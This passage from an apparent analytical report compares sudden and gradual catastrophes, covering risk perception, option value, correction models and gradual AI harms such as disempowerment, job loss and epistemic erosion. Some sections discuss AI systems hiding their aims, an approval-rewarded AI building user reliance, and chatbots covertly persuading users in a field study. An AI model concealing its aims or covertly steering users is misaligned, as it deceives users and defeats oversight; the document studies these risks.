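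Sunstein points out that the psychometric studies asked people to rate hazards on characteristics that the researchers had chosen. People may fear a hazard because they think it kills many people, and then also rate it as dreadful and uncontrollable. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth in perceived risk and marijuana 85th. It is hard to explain this gap by saying that smoking is less voluntary or less fair, so people's beliefs about how much harm each does seem a more likely explanation. "Dread" may explain little, because saying that people dread a hazard is almost the same as saying that they perceive it as a serious risk.

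People may also overlook benefits. Sunstein borrows Howard Margolis's example of parents in New York who demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts considered the risk small. When the work closed schools for weeks, many parents changed their minds. They had begun to notice the drawbacks of removing the asbestos, though their values had probably not changed.

Sunstein suggests testing the two views by asking people how many deaths each hazard causes and seeing whether their mistakes explain their fears. The evidence in *Rating the Risks* partly supports both views. Mistakes about yearly deaths cannot fully explain laypeople's risk ratings, which did not closely follow even their own estimates of those deaths. But their fear of nuclear power may have rested on exaggerated expectations of a disastrous year.

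Sunstein's position is also less one-sided than his criticism suggests. He calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse" and thinks that deaths involving special suffering deserve extra attention. People seem willing to pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden, unexpected one, partly because they dread cancer. So when they think about how one person dies, many find the slow death worse.

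The dispute later became more political. Sunstein's 2005 book on fear blamed conflicts over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and proposed giving more power to expert agencies insulated from politics, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticized this proposal in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). In a later reply, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic wrote that cultural values influence experts' judgments as well as the public's, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss popular fears as faulty reasoning.

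That argument is about who should decide, so it does not show that popular fears are accurate. *Fear of Democracy* also concedes that expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from divisive fights over whose vision of society should prevail.

Although Slovic defends lay judgment, he helped to reject the formula that automatically counts large accidents as worse. Sunstein wants to give the largest catastrophes extra weight, even though he distrusts lay judgment. He worries that the public neglects them because they are unlikely.

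We can tell a value from an error by asking people why they think a sudden AI takeover would be worse than gradual disempowerment. Some may answer that it would kill more people or that nobody could undo it, which are factual beliefs that could be wrong. Others may learn that the deaths, the average date and the chances of recovery are the same in both cases and still think it worse for humanity to lose everything in one day. They would be expressing a value, so more information would probably not change their minds.

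## Does a sudden catastrophe leave fewer chances for correction?

A sudden catastrophe often leaves fewer chances for correction, and this is probably the best reason to fear it more than a gradual one. But a gradual harm is easier to correct only if people notice it and can still change course. If they never notice it, or soon lose the ability to change course, a harm that unfolds over twenty years may be little easier to correct than one that takes a day. Some disasters that strike within minutes also follow long periods in which someone could have prevented them.

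### When is a loss irreversible?

Every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back in time. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. It is more useful to call an outcome irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree. People can replant a forest, for example, though the new one may have different plants and animals. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds that a loss can be irreparable even when people can do something about it, if what they can do is not enough.

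Sometimes people call a harm irreversible mainly to say that it is serious. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people sick, partly because sick people can recover. But a permanent loss can be trivial, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. Sunstein compares this to the rule American courts follow when someone asks them to stop a project before trial, which requires the harm to be both irreparable and serious.

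Economists use "irreversible" more narrowly, for costs that nobody can recover. A company can resell a bond, but it cannot recover money it spends on advertising. By spending that money, it also gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its decision.

A loss can also be irreversible because the thing lost was unique. If tigers died out, a large sum of money would not make up for the loss, because people do not value tigers the way they value money. Sunstein calls such goods "incommensurable", meaning that a single scale misrepresents how people value them, not that they are infinitely valuable.

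None of these meanings depends on speed. Fire can destroy an archive in one night or damp can destroy it over 50 years, and the documents are lost either way. A citywide power cut is sudden but easy to reverse. Speed matters because it affects how much time people have to act before a loss becomes irreversible.

### The value of being able to change one's mind

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why keeping a choice open can be valuable. They imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot undo logging. When they are unsure what the forest is worth and expect to find out, preserving it has an extra value beyond its direct benefits, which economists call *option value* or *quasi-option value*. The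 economist Claude Henry developed the same idea in the same year.

A simple example shows how it works. Suppose that a step pays 10 in each of two periods, but that there is a 30% chance it will also cost 50 in the second. By the start of the second period, people know whether the cost is coming. The step has a different expected value under each of three conditions:

take it now, with no way back: 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

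wait one period and learn: 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

take it now, and undo it in time if necessary: 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17

Waiting gives up the first payment of 10 but avoids the cost of 50, because people take the step only if they learn that it is safe. Being able to undo the step is much better, because people collect the first payment and still avoid the cost. In this example, that ability is worth 12, the difference between 17 and 5.

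Waiting is useful here only because people learn something. If they waited and learned nothing, they would face an expected loss in the second period (10 − 15 = −5), so they would never take the step and would end up with 0. That is worse than taking it immediately. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of learning as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

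Here B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits without and with the step, and E is the expected value. The first term is the expected benefit if people learn before they choose, and the second is the expected benefit if they choose without learning. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. In the example it is 7 − 0 = 7.

For someone deciding whether to wait, the OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead subtracts the value of the best immediate choice from the value of waiting, which gives 7 − 5 = 2 here. Fisher argues that his measure is equivalent to the one used in investment theory, which is also 2 in this example, but the two are equal only when the best immediate choice is to hold back.

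Being able to wait can reverse a decision. People who must choose now or never should take the step if the chance of the large loss is below 40%, but people who can wait and learn should take it immediately only if the chance is below 25%. If the chance is between 25% and 40%, people who can wait should postpone the step, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor taking it now.

The size of option value varies widely in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

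Most decisions are also not all-or-nothing. A government can cut down a tenth of a forest, for example. Earlier economists concluded that the prospect of learning often does not favor caution in such cases, because people who expect a warning in time may sensibly take a larger step now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the case for caution holds more widely, because earlier work treated sufficient conditions for it as necessary. They accept two exceptions but think neither is likely to matter much in practice.

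A more practical difficulty is that precautions can be irreversible too. Regulators who delay a new drug can still approve it later, but that doesn't help patients who die in the meantime. Similarly, Sunstein argues that reducing fossil fuel use can mean relying more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and that money spent on new equipment is hard to recover. Option value therefore favors whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is not always leaving things as they are.

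*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. Regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing irreversible harms later, and they should take special precautions against the worst case when harms could be catastrophic. The first principle may apply to a slow, permanent loss long before anyone considers it a catastrophe.

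A gradual harm resembles the step worth 17 only if people learn of the danger and can still undo what they did. If they learn of it early but can no longer act, the knowledge doesn't help them and the step is worth 5.

### Correction over time

The advantage of having more time can be put into numbers. The model below is an illustration, and its figures do not describe any real danger. Suppose that a harmful process lasts for 20 periods and that people have some chance of correcting it in each one. If the chances are q₁, q₂ and so on, and each is independent of the others, the probability that nobody ever corrects the process is

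(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q₂₀)

If people have an independent 20% chance of correcting a gradual catastrophe in each of 20 periods, the chance that they never correct it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A sudden catastrophe that gives them a single 20% chance goes uncorrected 80% of the time. On these assumptions, the gradual process is far safer, even though people are no better at correcting it in any one period.

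If the chance of correction instead shrinks by 30% each period, from 20% to 14%, then 9.8%, and so on, the process goes uncorrected about 49% of the time after 20 periods. Most of the useful chances come early. The figure is 55% after five periods, and the next 15 lower it by only six points. Even if the process continued forever, the figure would stay at about 49%. More time helps only while people keep their *capacity for correction*, which is their ability to notice that something is going wrong and change it.

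The model also assumes that a failure to correct the process in one period doesn't make failure in the next more likely. This is optimistic, because the cause of a failure often persists. Suppose nobody can detect 75% of problems, and people have an 80% chance per period of correcting each of the rest. The overall chance of correction in the first period is again 20%, but after 20 periods about 75% of the problems remain uncorrected.

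The table compares the four cases. The last column counts the harm done before people correct the process, assuming that a gradual process does equal harm in each period, that each chance to correct it comes just before that period's harm, and that correction prevents later harm but doesn't repair earlier harm.

| Illustrative case | Never corrected | Expected share of the total harm |
|---|---|---|
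| One 20% chance before a sudden catastrophe | 80% | 80% |
| Twenty chances of 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Twenty chances that start at 20% and shrink by 30% each time | 49% | 54% |
| Twenty periods, but three in four problems are undetectable | 75% | 75% |

Even in the best case, a fifth of the harm happens, so a society that reliably corrects its mistakes can still lose a great deal before correcting them.

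Fisheries are one example of how people can lose the ability to correct a problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that people systematically overexploit resources like fisheries, even where laws are meant to restrain them. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a population can bear, and people who profit from fishing press for optimistic estimates, so evidence of a decline may accumulate without anyone reducing the catch.

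People can have more than one chance to prevent a sudden disaster. Engineers may inspect a dam once a year for 20 years before it fails within an hour. If each inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding and fixing the fault, the risk that all 20 inspections fail is about 1%, the same as for the gradual process with constant chances. The risk depends on how many good chances people have before the point of no return, and that number depends on the length of warning, not on how quickly the deaths follow.

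Careful design can create chances for correction, as it has in aviation and nuclear power. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, both industries have managed rare, destructive failures well. Engineers build in several layers of protection so that one broken part does not cause a disaster, and operators study small failures. Nuclear power also depends on relatively few plants with skilled staff, which makes it easier to monitor.

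Slow harms can be worse than sudden ones even when people know how to reduce them. The article compares the 1986 Chernobyl accident with air pollution from American coal plants. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterward, and the article gives a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. The coal plants caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone, down from 23,600 in 2004, after regulators tightened controls. Thousands of people a year still died while regulators were correcting the problem.

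Much environmental regulation works this way. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made cars cleaner. The article counts this as a success provided the environment does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Slow correction is safest when the damage is also slow and stays reversible.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge offered a general explanation of why people correct technologies too late. In his best-known statement, he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and added that by the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

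Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict air pollution or the problems of leaded gasoline. Decades later the problems were obvious, but so much depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too. Companies and workers who depend on a technology also have a reason to defend it.

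In terms of the model, people have to see a problem and still be able to change its cause. If the two are independent, the chance of correction in a given year is

chance that people see the problem × chance that they can still change it

Suppose, again for illustration, that the first chance rises steadily from 0 to 100% over ten years while the second falls steadily from 100% to 0. Their product is zero at the start, 25% after five years and zero again at the end. The best time to act is in the middle, when people know something about the problem and still have some control. But if clear evidence appears only after change has become impossible, the product is zero throughout, and a process lasting a century would give people no more opportunity to correct it than one lasting a week.

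The dilemma affects sudden and gradual harms differently. A technology that causes no damage until one great failure may give people little evidence of danger beforehand, so they are likely to see the problem too late. A gradual harm produces evidence as it grows, but people also have years to become dependent on its cause.

Collingridge's remedy was to favor "corrigible" decisions. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if any damage they can't soon repair at low cost is small. He recognized that such decisions can cost more. A town that rents temporary classrooms until it knows how many children will move there may pay more per year than one that builds a school.

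Croy objects that people cannot tell how much to give up for corrigibility unless they can predict something about the mistakes they will make. In the example with three conditions, being able to undo the step was worth 12, but calculating that figure requires knowing the 30% chance and the loss of 50. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much to give up to prepare for it. Future mistakes might also be too small to justify the sacrifice.

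This is a good objection to making every technology as corrigible as possible, but it doesn't defeat the weaker claim that corrigibility deserves some weight when people know little. Croy himself recommends developing a range of alternatives, including some that are easy to correct. He also points out that ignorance is rarely complete. People in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car.

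The record of regulation supports this more moderate view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a pollutant that chemists already understand. Regulators can then recognize the danger early. They have had more trouble with newly identified kinds of harm, with technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define, and with risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation.

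### Can a smaller accident prompt action?

A sudden accident can make people more willing to act, even if it teaches them nothing new about the risk. Political scientists use the term *focusing events* for sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a public problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some of these events change policy. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events can reveal policy failures, mobilize people and open a "window of opportunity" for change, but their effects vary over time and between policy areas.

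The political scientist John Kingdon, who introduced the idea of a focusing event, defined it broadly. Birkland (2018) argues for limiting the term to events that are sudden and unpredictable and push other matters off the agenda. On this narrower definition, a slow decline cannot be a focusing event, although it may produce one, as when a polluted river catches fire. Slower events can also get attention. The COVID-19 pandemic developed over months and fits the narrower definition poorly, yet it profoundly affected what the US Congress discussed.

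In the correction model, an accident could restore some of people's lost capacity to correct the process. Suppose the chance of correction starts at 20% and shrinks by 30% each period. If a small accident after five periods raises it back to 20%, and it then shrinks at the same rate, the chance that nobody ever corrects the process falls from 49% to 27%. This assumes the accident has the same cause as the larger danger, people react in a useful way, and it happens before they have lost control. If any of these assumptions is false, the accident adds harm without making the larger catastrophe less likely.

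Writers on AI disagree about whether to expect a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that alerts people to the danger of a larger one. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes the hopeful case that a conspicuous failure could change which concerns politicians consider reasonable. Measures that now seem politically impossible, such as pauses or compulsory oversight, might then get serious discussion.

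*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists three conditions for this to happen: the event has to surprise the public, people have to believe that AI caused it, and it has to turn them against further AI development. The last condition could easily fail. After a cyberattack by an AI system, for example, a government might decide that it needs more powerful AI to defend itself.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticizes hoping for disasters that campaigners are supposed to prevent. It also denies that people who see a disaster will realize that the campaigners were right and readily do what they suggest. A reader's comment on the post adds that investigators of major industrial accidents usually find many earlier signs of trouble, which people had reasons to ignore and which nothing terrible immediately followed. Sociologists call this "normalization of deviance". Small accidents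 can therefore make people less able to correct a danger, because they learn to see it as tolerable.

A useful response also requires knowing what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligent AI, gives the example of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the cause and change the design, and six of the next seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. The article contrasts this with unexpected behavior by AI systems and argues that people must prepare beforehand to make use of a warning.

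By contrast, the post *Warning shots* argues that no disaster is necessary to prompt action, because people are becoming more concerned anyway and mostly need to pay attention to the problem and understand it. Job losses could also create political support for stopping AI. If so, a gradual harm could prompt action against a sudden one.

These arguments are about politics, and there is little evidence so far about how governments would respond to an AI disaster. Evidence from earthquakes and oil spills may not apply, because AI systems, unlike these hazards, could hide their aims. If they did, as in Christiano's fast failure, the absence of small accidents would not show that they were safe, and the first unmistakable warning might come too late for correction.

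### What Slovic's scales leave out

People may fear sudden catastrophes because they leave no chance to recover. The psychometric studies cannot directly test whether irreversibility raises dread, because none of Slovic's scales measures it. The closest measures are three characteristics in his dread factor: how uncontrollable a risk is, how hard it is to reduce, and how much it threatens future generations.

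The control scale mainly measures whether people can avoid a harm, for instance through skill or care, rather than whether they can repair it afterward. A skilled climber has a good deal of control over the risk of falling but cannot reverse a fatal fall. Train passengers have no control over delays, yet the harm from a delay is easy to repair.

Calling a risk "not easily reduced" comes closer to saying that people lack the capacity for correction, since it describes what they can do about an existing danger. But it refers only to future harm. A government can greatly reduce the risk from lead paint by banning it, but the ban will not restore the health of children already injured by lead.

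Threat to future generations measures how far a harm extends in time, so it should often go with irreversibility. Its strong relation to dread and perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis is consistent with people caring about permanent losses. But respondents may also have been thinking of the number of future victims, or the unfairness of harming people who had no say. A threat to future generations also need not be permanent, because later generations may be able to end it.

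Researchers could close this gap with two new scales. One would rate how completely people could restore what a hazard had damaged, and at what cost. The other would rate how likely people are to notice the harm and stop it while they still can. On the first scale, a slow extinction of species would probably score badly and a short power cut would score well, however suddenly the harm began.

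## Which gradual AI harms could still be reversed?

On present evidence, people could still reverse most of the gradual harm AI has done, but some kinds would become harder to reverse as they grew. Economic harm can permanently set back individual workers, yet voters and governments remain able to respond. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the people who would have to reverse it. Epistemic erosion would make it harder for people to agree that anything had gone wrong.

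### Temporary and permanent loss of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They focus on whether people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, rather than on the usual question of whether humans control the AI systems. People could lose that kind of control without any AI gaining it, if AI merely disrupted the systems they depend on.

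Chin and colleagues apply the definition to individuals, groups and humanity as a whole. To be in control, people must be able to set and change goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must have compatible goals. Control also comes in levels. Someone who lets a navigation app choose the route but still chooses the destination has given up only a low level of control.

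A loss of control can also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call human disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term future and every realistic way of getting it back. This could happen even if people stayed alive and prosperous. Evidence that people delegate many decisions to AI does not show that they have permanently lost control, because they may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it.

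People may not know whether they can still reverse a gradual harm until they try. A ministry could keep the legal right to overrule its AI system for years after the last official who understood the work had retired. Running the ministry without the system for a week would be a better test of whether its staff could still do the work than reading the law.

### Why disempowerment might become permanent

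To reverse gradual disempowerment, people would have to regain influence over companies, governments and culture. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could do this, because the process removes the leverage they would need. Strikes and taxes no longer give people bargaining power once AI does the work, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to carry out what they voted for.

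Suppose, for illustration, that strikes, governments' dependence on taxpayers and elections each give people an independent 30% chance per decade of forcing a correction. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If strikes and taxes lose their force, only the 30% chance from elections is left. If lobbying by AI companies then halves the chance that an election changes anything, that falls to 15%. People would have lost more than three-quarters of their original chance of correcting the process, even though elections would look much the same throughout.

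A country or company that returned work to people would also fall behind competitors that did not. Sahoo adds that people may lack the social standing to challenge AI decisions if institutions have often bypassed them.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811–12, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks today's workers may be better placed to organize, because many of those whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled.

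These examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance usually succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers no longer need people and automated security forces can contain a revolt. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before most people have lost much.

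Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. A region that kept people in charge could show others how to recover, if it could withstand competition from regions that did not. But his account of "lock-in" supports the pessimists. Once a standard such as a railway gauge has spread, the money invested in it and the routines built around it make it hard to replace, even if it was never the best choice.

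Others argue that people could keep their influence by owning assets. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own assets that bring in a large income, which superhuman AI could invest for them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagrees. The case for ownership works better for humanity as a whole than for most people, because only a small fraction would have such assets, as *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* itself says. Owners could also lose their property rights if they no longer influenced the government that enforced them.

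AI systems that do what their users want might also warn people in time. Citizens could ask an AI adviser whether a proposed reform would eventually leave them powerless, and reject it if so. This would greatly improve the sensing part of Chin and colleagues' control loop, but people would still have to act on the warnings. Each company might learn that replacing its staff was bad for society and do it anyway, because a competitor would otherwise do it first. And if a government had already stopped listening to its citizens, a law-abiding AI might refuse to help them force the government to change.

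Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad at all. The aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regard that as a disaster. His objection concerns the severity of the loss rather than its permanence, since the aristocracy never regained its former position. The comparison is incomplete, because aristocrats kept the protection of the law and lost power to other people, who shared most of their basic needs.

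According to a reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger think disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter agrees, on the grounds that humanity's potential might technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire ruled the earth and had killed almost everyone else. By that standard, a loss can be permanent for nearly everyone and still not count as existential.

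### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with AI

Some direct evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, those with a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which can make such harm more likely. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships,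 lifestyle and health. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 cases daily.

In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These users noticed a problem and could write their own messages next time, although they could not unsend the old ones.

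Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They do not know why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than average. If companies train AI on such ratings, they may reward behavior that weakens people's judgment, and they will get few complaints to alert them to the problem.

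The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterward. It also covered single conversations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with lasting changes in how society works. Losing a skill counted as disempowerment only if the person needed it to understand the world or act on their values.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance could build up over a longer relationship with an AI that only gives advice. Reliance is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, and it changes as follows:

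reliance next period = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05 (values chosen for illustration), reliance rises toward 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%. If the messages then stop building reliance, it falls by 5% each period and halves in about 14 periods, but if δ were zero, it would never fall.

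In the model, an AI that developers reward for users' approval has an incentive to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy builds no reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but some in sessions of 16. Clearing the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much of a person's power it can take. But neither measure restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice. Recovery could also be harder than the model implies, because the model doesn't include the loss of unused skills.

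An individual who relies too much on AI can therefore often recover, though with some difficulty. Companies and governments are less free to cut back if their competitors keep using AI. In theory, gradual disempowerment is the clearest example among the three harms of a problem that becomes harder to correct over time, because each loss of leverage makes the next one harder to prevent. However, the evidence so far concerns individual users and does not show that citizens have already lost the power to change course.

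### Economic harm

Reversing economic harm could mean restoring people's jobs, incomes or share of wealth. Governments could do much of this through taxes, benefits, retraining and labor law, as long as voters and legislators supported it.

The harm from AI layoffs is still small relative to the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They also estimated that construction work linked to data centers had grown by 319,000 jobs beyond the general construction trend since 2022.

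The two figures do not show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. The first counts only announced layoffs that companies blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The second estimates growth above a trend, and the work ends when the data centers are finished. In June, Goldman itself modeled AI's net effect as a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects.

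There is no clear sign in recent months that AI-related job losses are accelerating. According to Lichtenberg, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but a single month's total does not show how much of the shortfall was due to AI.

The harm to people who lose their jobs may last. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that people who had lost jobs since 2025 in occupations exposed to AI took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Not all of them lost their jobs because of AI. Goldman found effects of similar size in earlier waves of automation, using data back to 1979. Workers in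 those waves also had slower wage growth for years afterward.

Age affects how well workers recover from losing a job to technology. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than workers displaced for other reasons, while younger ones took about three weeks longer. In the earlier waves, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as others displaced by technology. A retraining program might therefore help a 25-year-old recover almost completely but come too late for a 60-year-old. The government could replace the older worker's income but could not restore the rest of their career.

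Young people may be harmed in a way that doesn't show up in layoff figures. Lichtenberg cites a Stanford study of payroll data, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of similarly aged workers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to reduced hiring. People who are never hired aren't counted as laid off, and they may never learn that AI was the reason.

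The slow start may also be misleading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman regards the wave as delayed and expects companies to continue hiring and firing few people for another year. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Lichtenberg explains that the wave might then arrive quickly because companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for recessions. Years of gradual technical change could then cause a sudden loss of jobs when tax revenue is already falling and many other people are looking for work.

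Such losses would only slightly reduce people's capacity to correct them while the economy still needs most people's work. Unemployed workers have less money for political campaigns and cannot strike, while the owners of AI companies gain money they can use to oppose higher taxes. But unemployed people keep their votes, and a large group of angry voters can frighten a government. The government can also tax profits if its revenue from wages falls. If the economy stopped needing most people's work, economic harm would turn into gradual disempowerment and become much harder to reverse.

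### Epistemic erosion

False beliefs are often easy to correct, but epistemic erosion is hard to reverse because it damages a society's trust in its sources of knowledge. Reversing it would require reliable ways to check claims, along with journalists, scientists, courts and teachers whom most of the public believed. Those groups would have to lead the recovery, but the harm consists largely of people no longer believing them.

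AI could damage shared knowledge by persuading people of whatever its owners want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, championship debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even after they had practiced against it. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length, so its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly.

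Persuading people in an arranged conversation is different from changing their opinions through everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the difference with 3,160 registered voters from three US states in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to spend eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

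| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

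The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals, and all changes in attitude are in the direction that the chatbot argued. The covert effect was so small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings got more than twice as many covert arguments, but they were not persuaded more.

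Participants in the covert group also became slightly suspicious. They were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as others did. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably change more minds, but users would notice the persuasion more easily. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could also detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time, since the arguments have to appear in those answers.

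The test could overstate or understate how much a company could shift opinion. Many people have no firm view on basic income, so opinions about abortion or immigration would probably move less. But a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive, rather than only give it instructions, and could continue for years. Participants also answered immediately after the conversation, so the 21-point effect does not measure lasting change. In a separate test about social media, a persuasive chatbot's effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks.

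Non-experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use the technology. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than the field experiment.

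AI can also help correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. These conversations only work if people are willing to have them and trust the AI enough to consider its arguments, and someone who has concluded that no source can be trusted has little reason to do either.

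None of these studies measures epistemic erosion as a whole. People could keep all their political opinions and still lose the ability to tell a real recording from a fabricated one. A company can change a biased chatbot's instructions in a day, but nobody can restore general trust that way, because the mistrust comes from many sources and may often be justified.

In theory, epistemic erosion fits the picture of shrinking capacity fairly well, because it damages people's ability to notice problems, including the erosion itself. The field experiment gives some reason to think that covert persuasion by chatbots, one cause of this erosion, is weaker and easier to detect than many people feared. Some losses could still be permanent. If fabricated documents entered an archive and nobody recorded which documents were genuine, later historians might have no way to tell them apart.

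## What does the slow response to climate change show?

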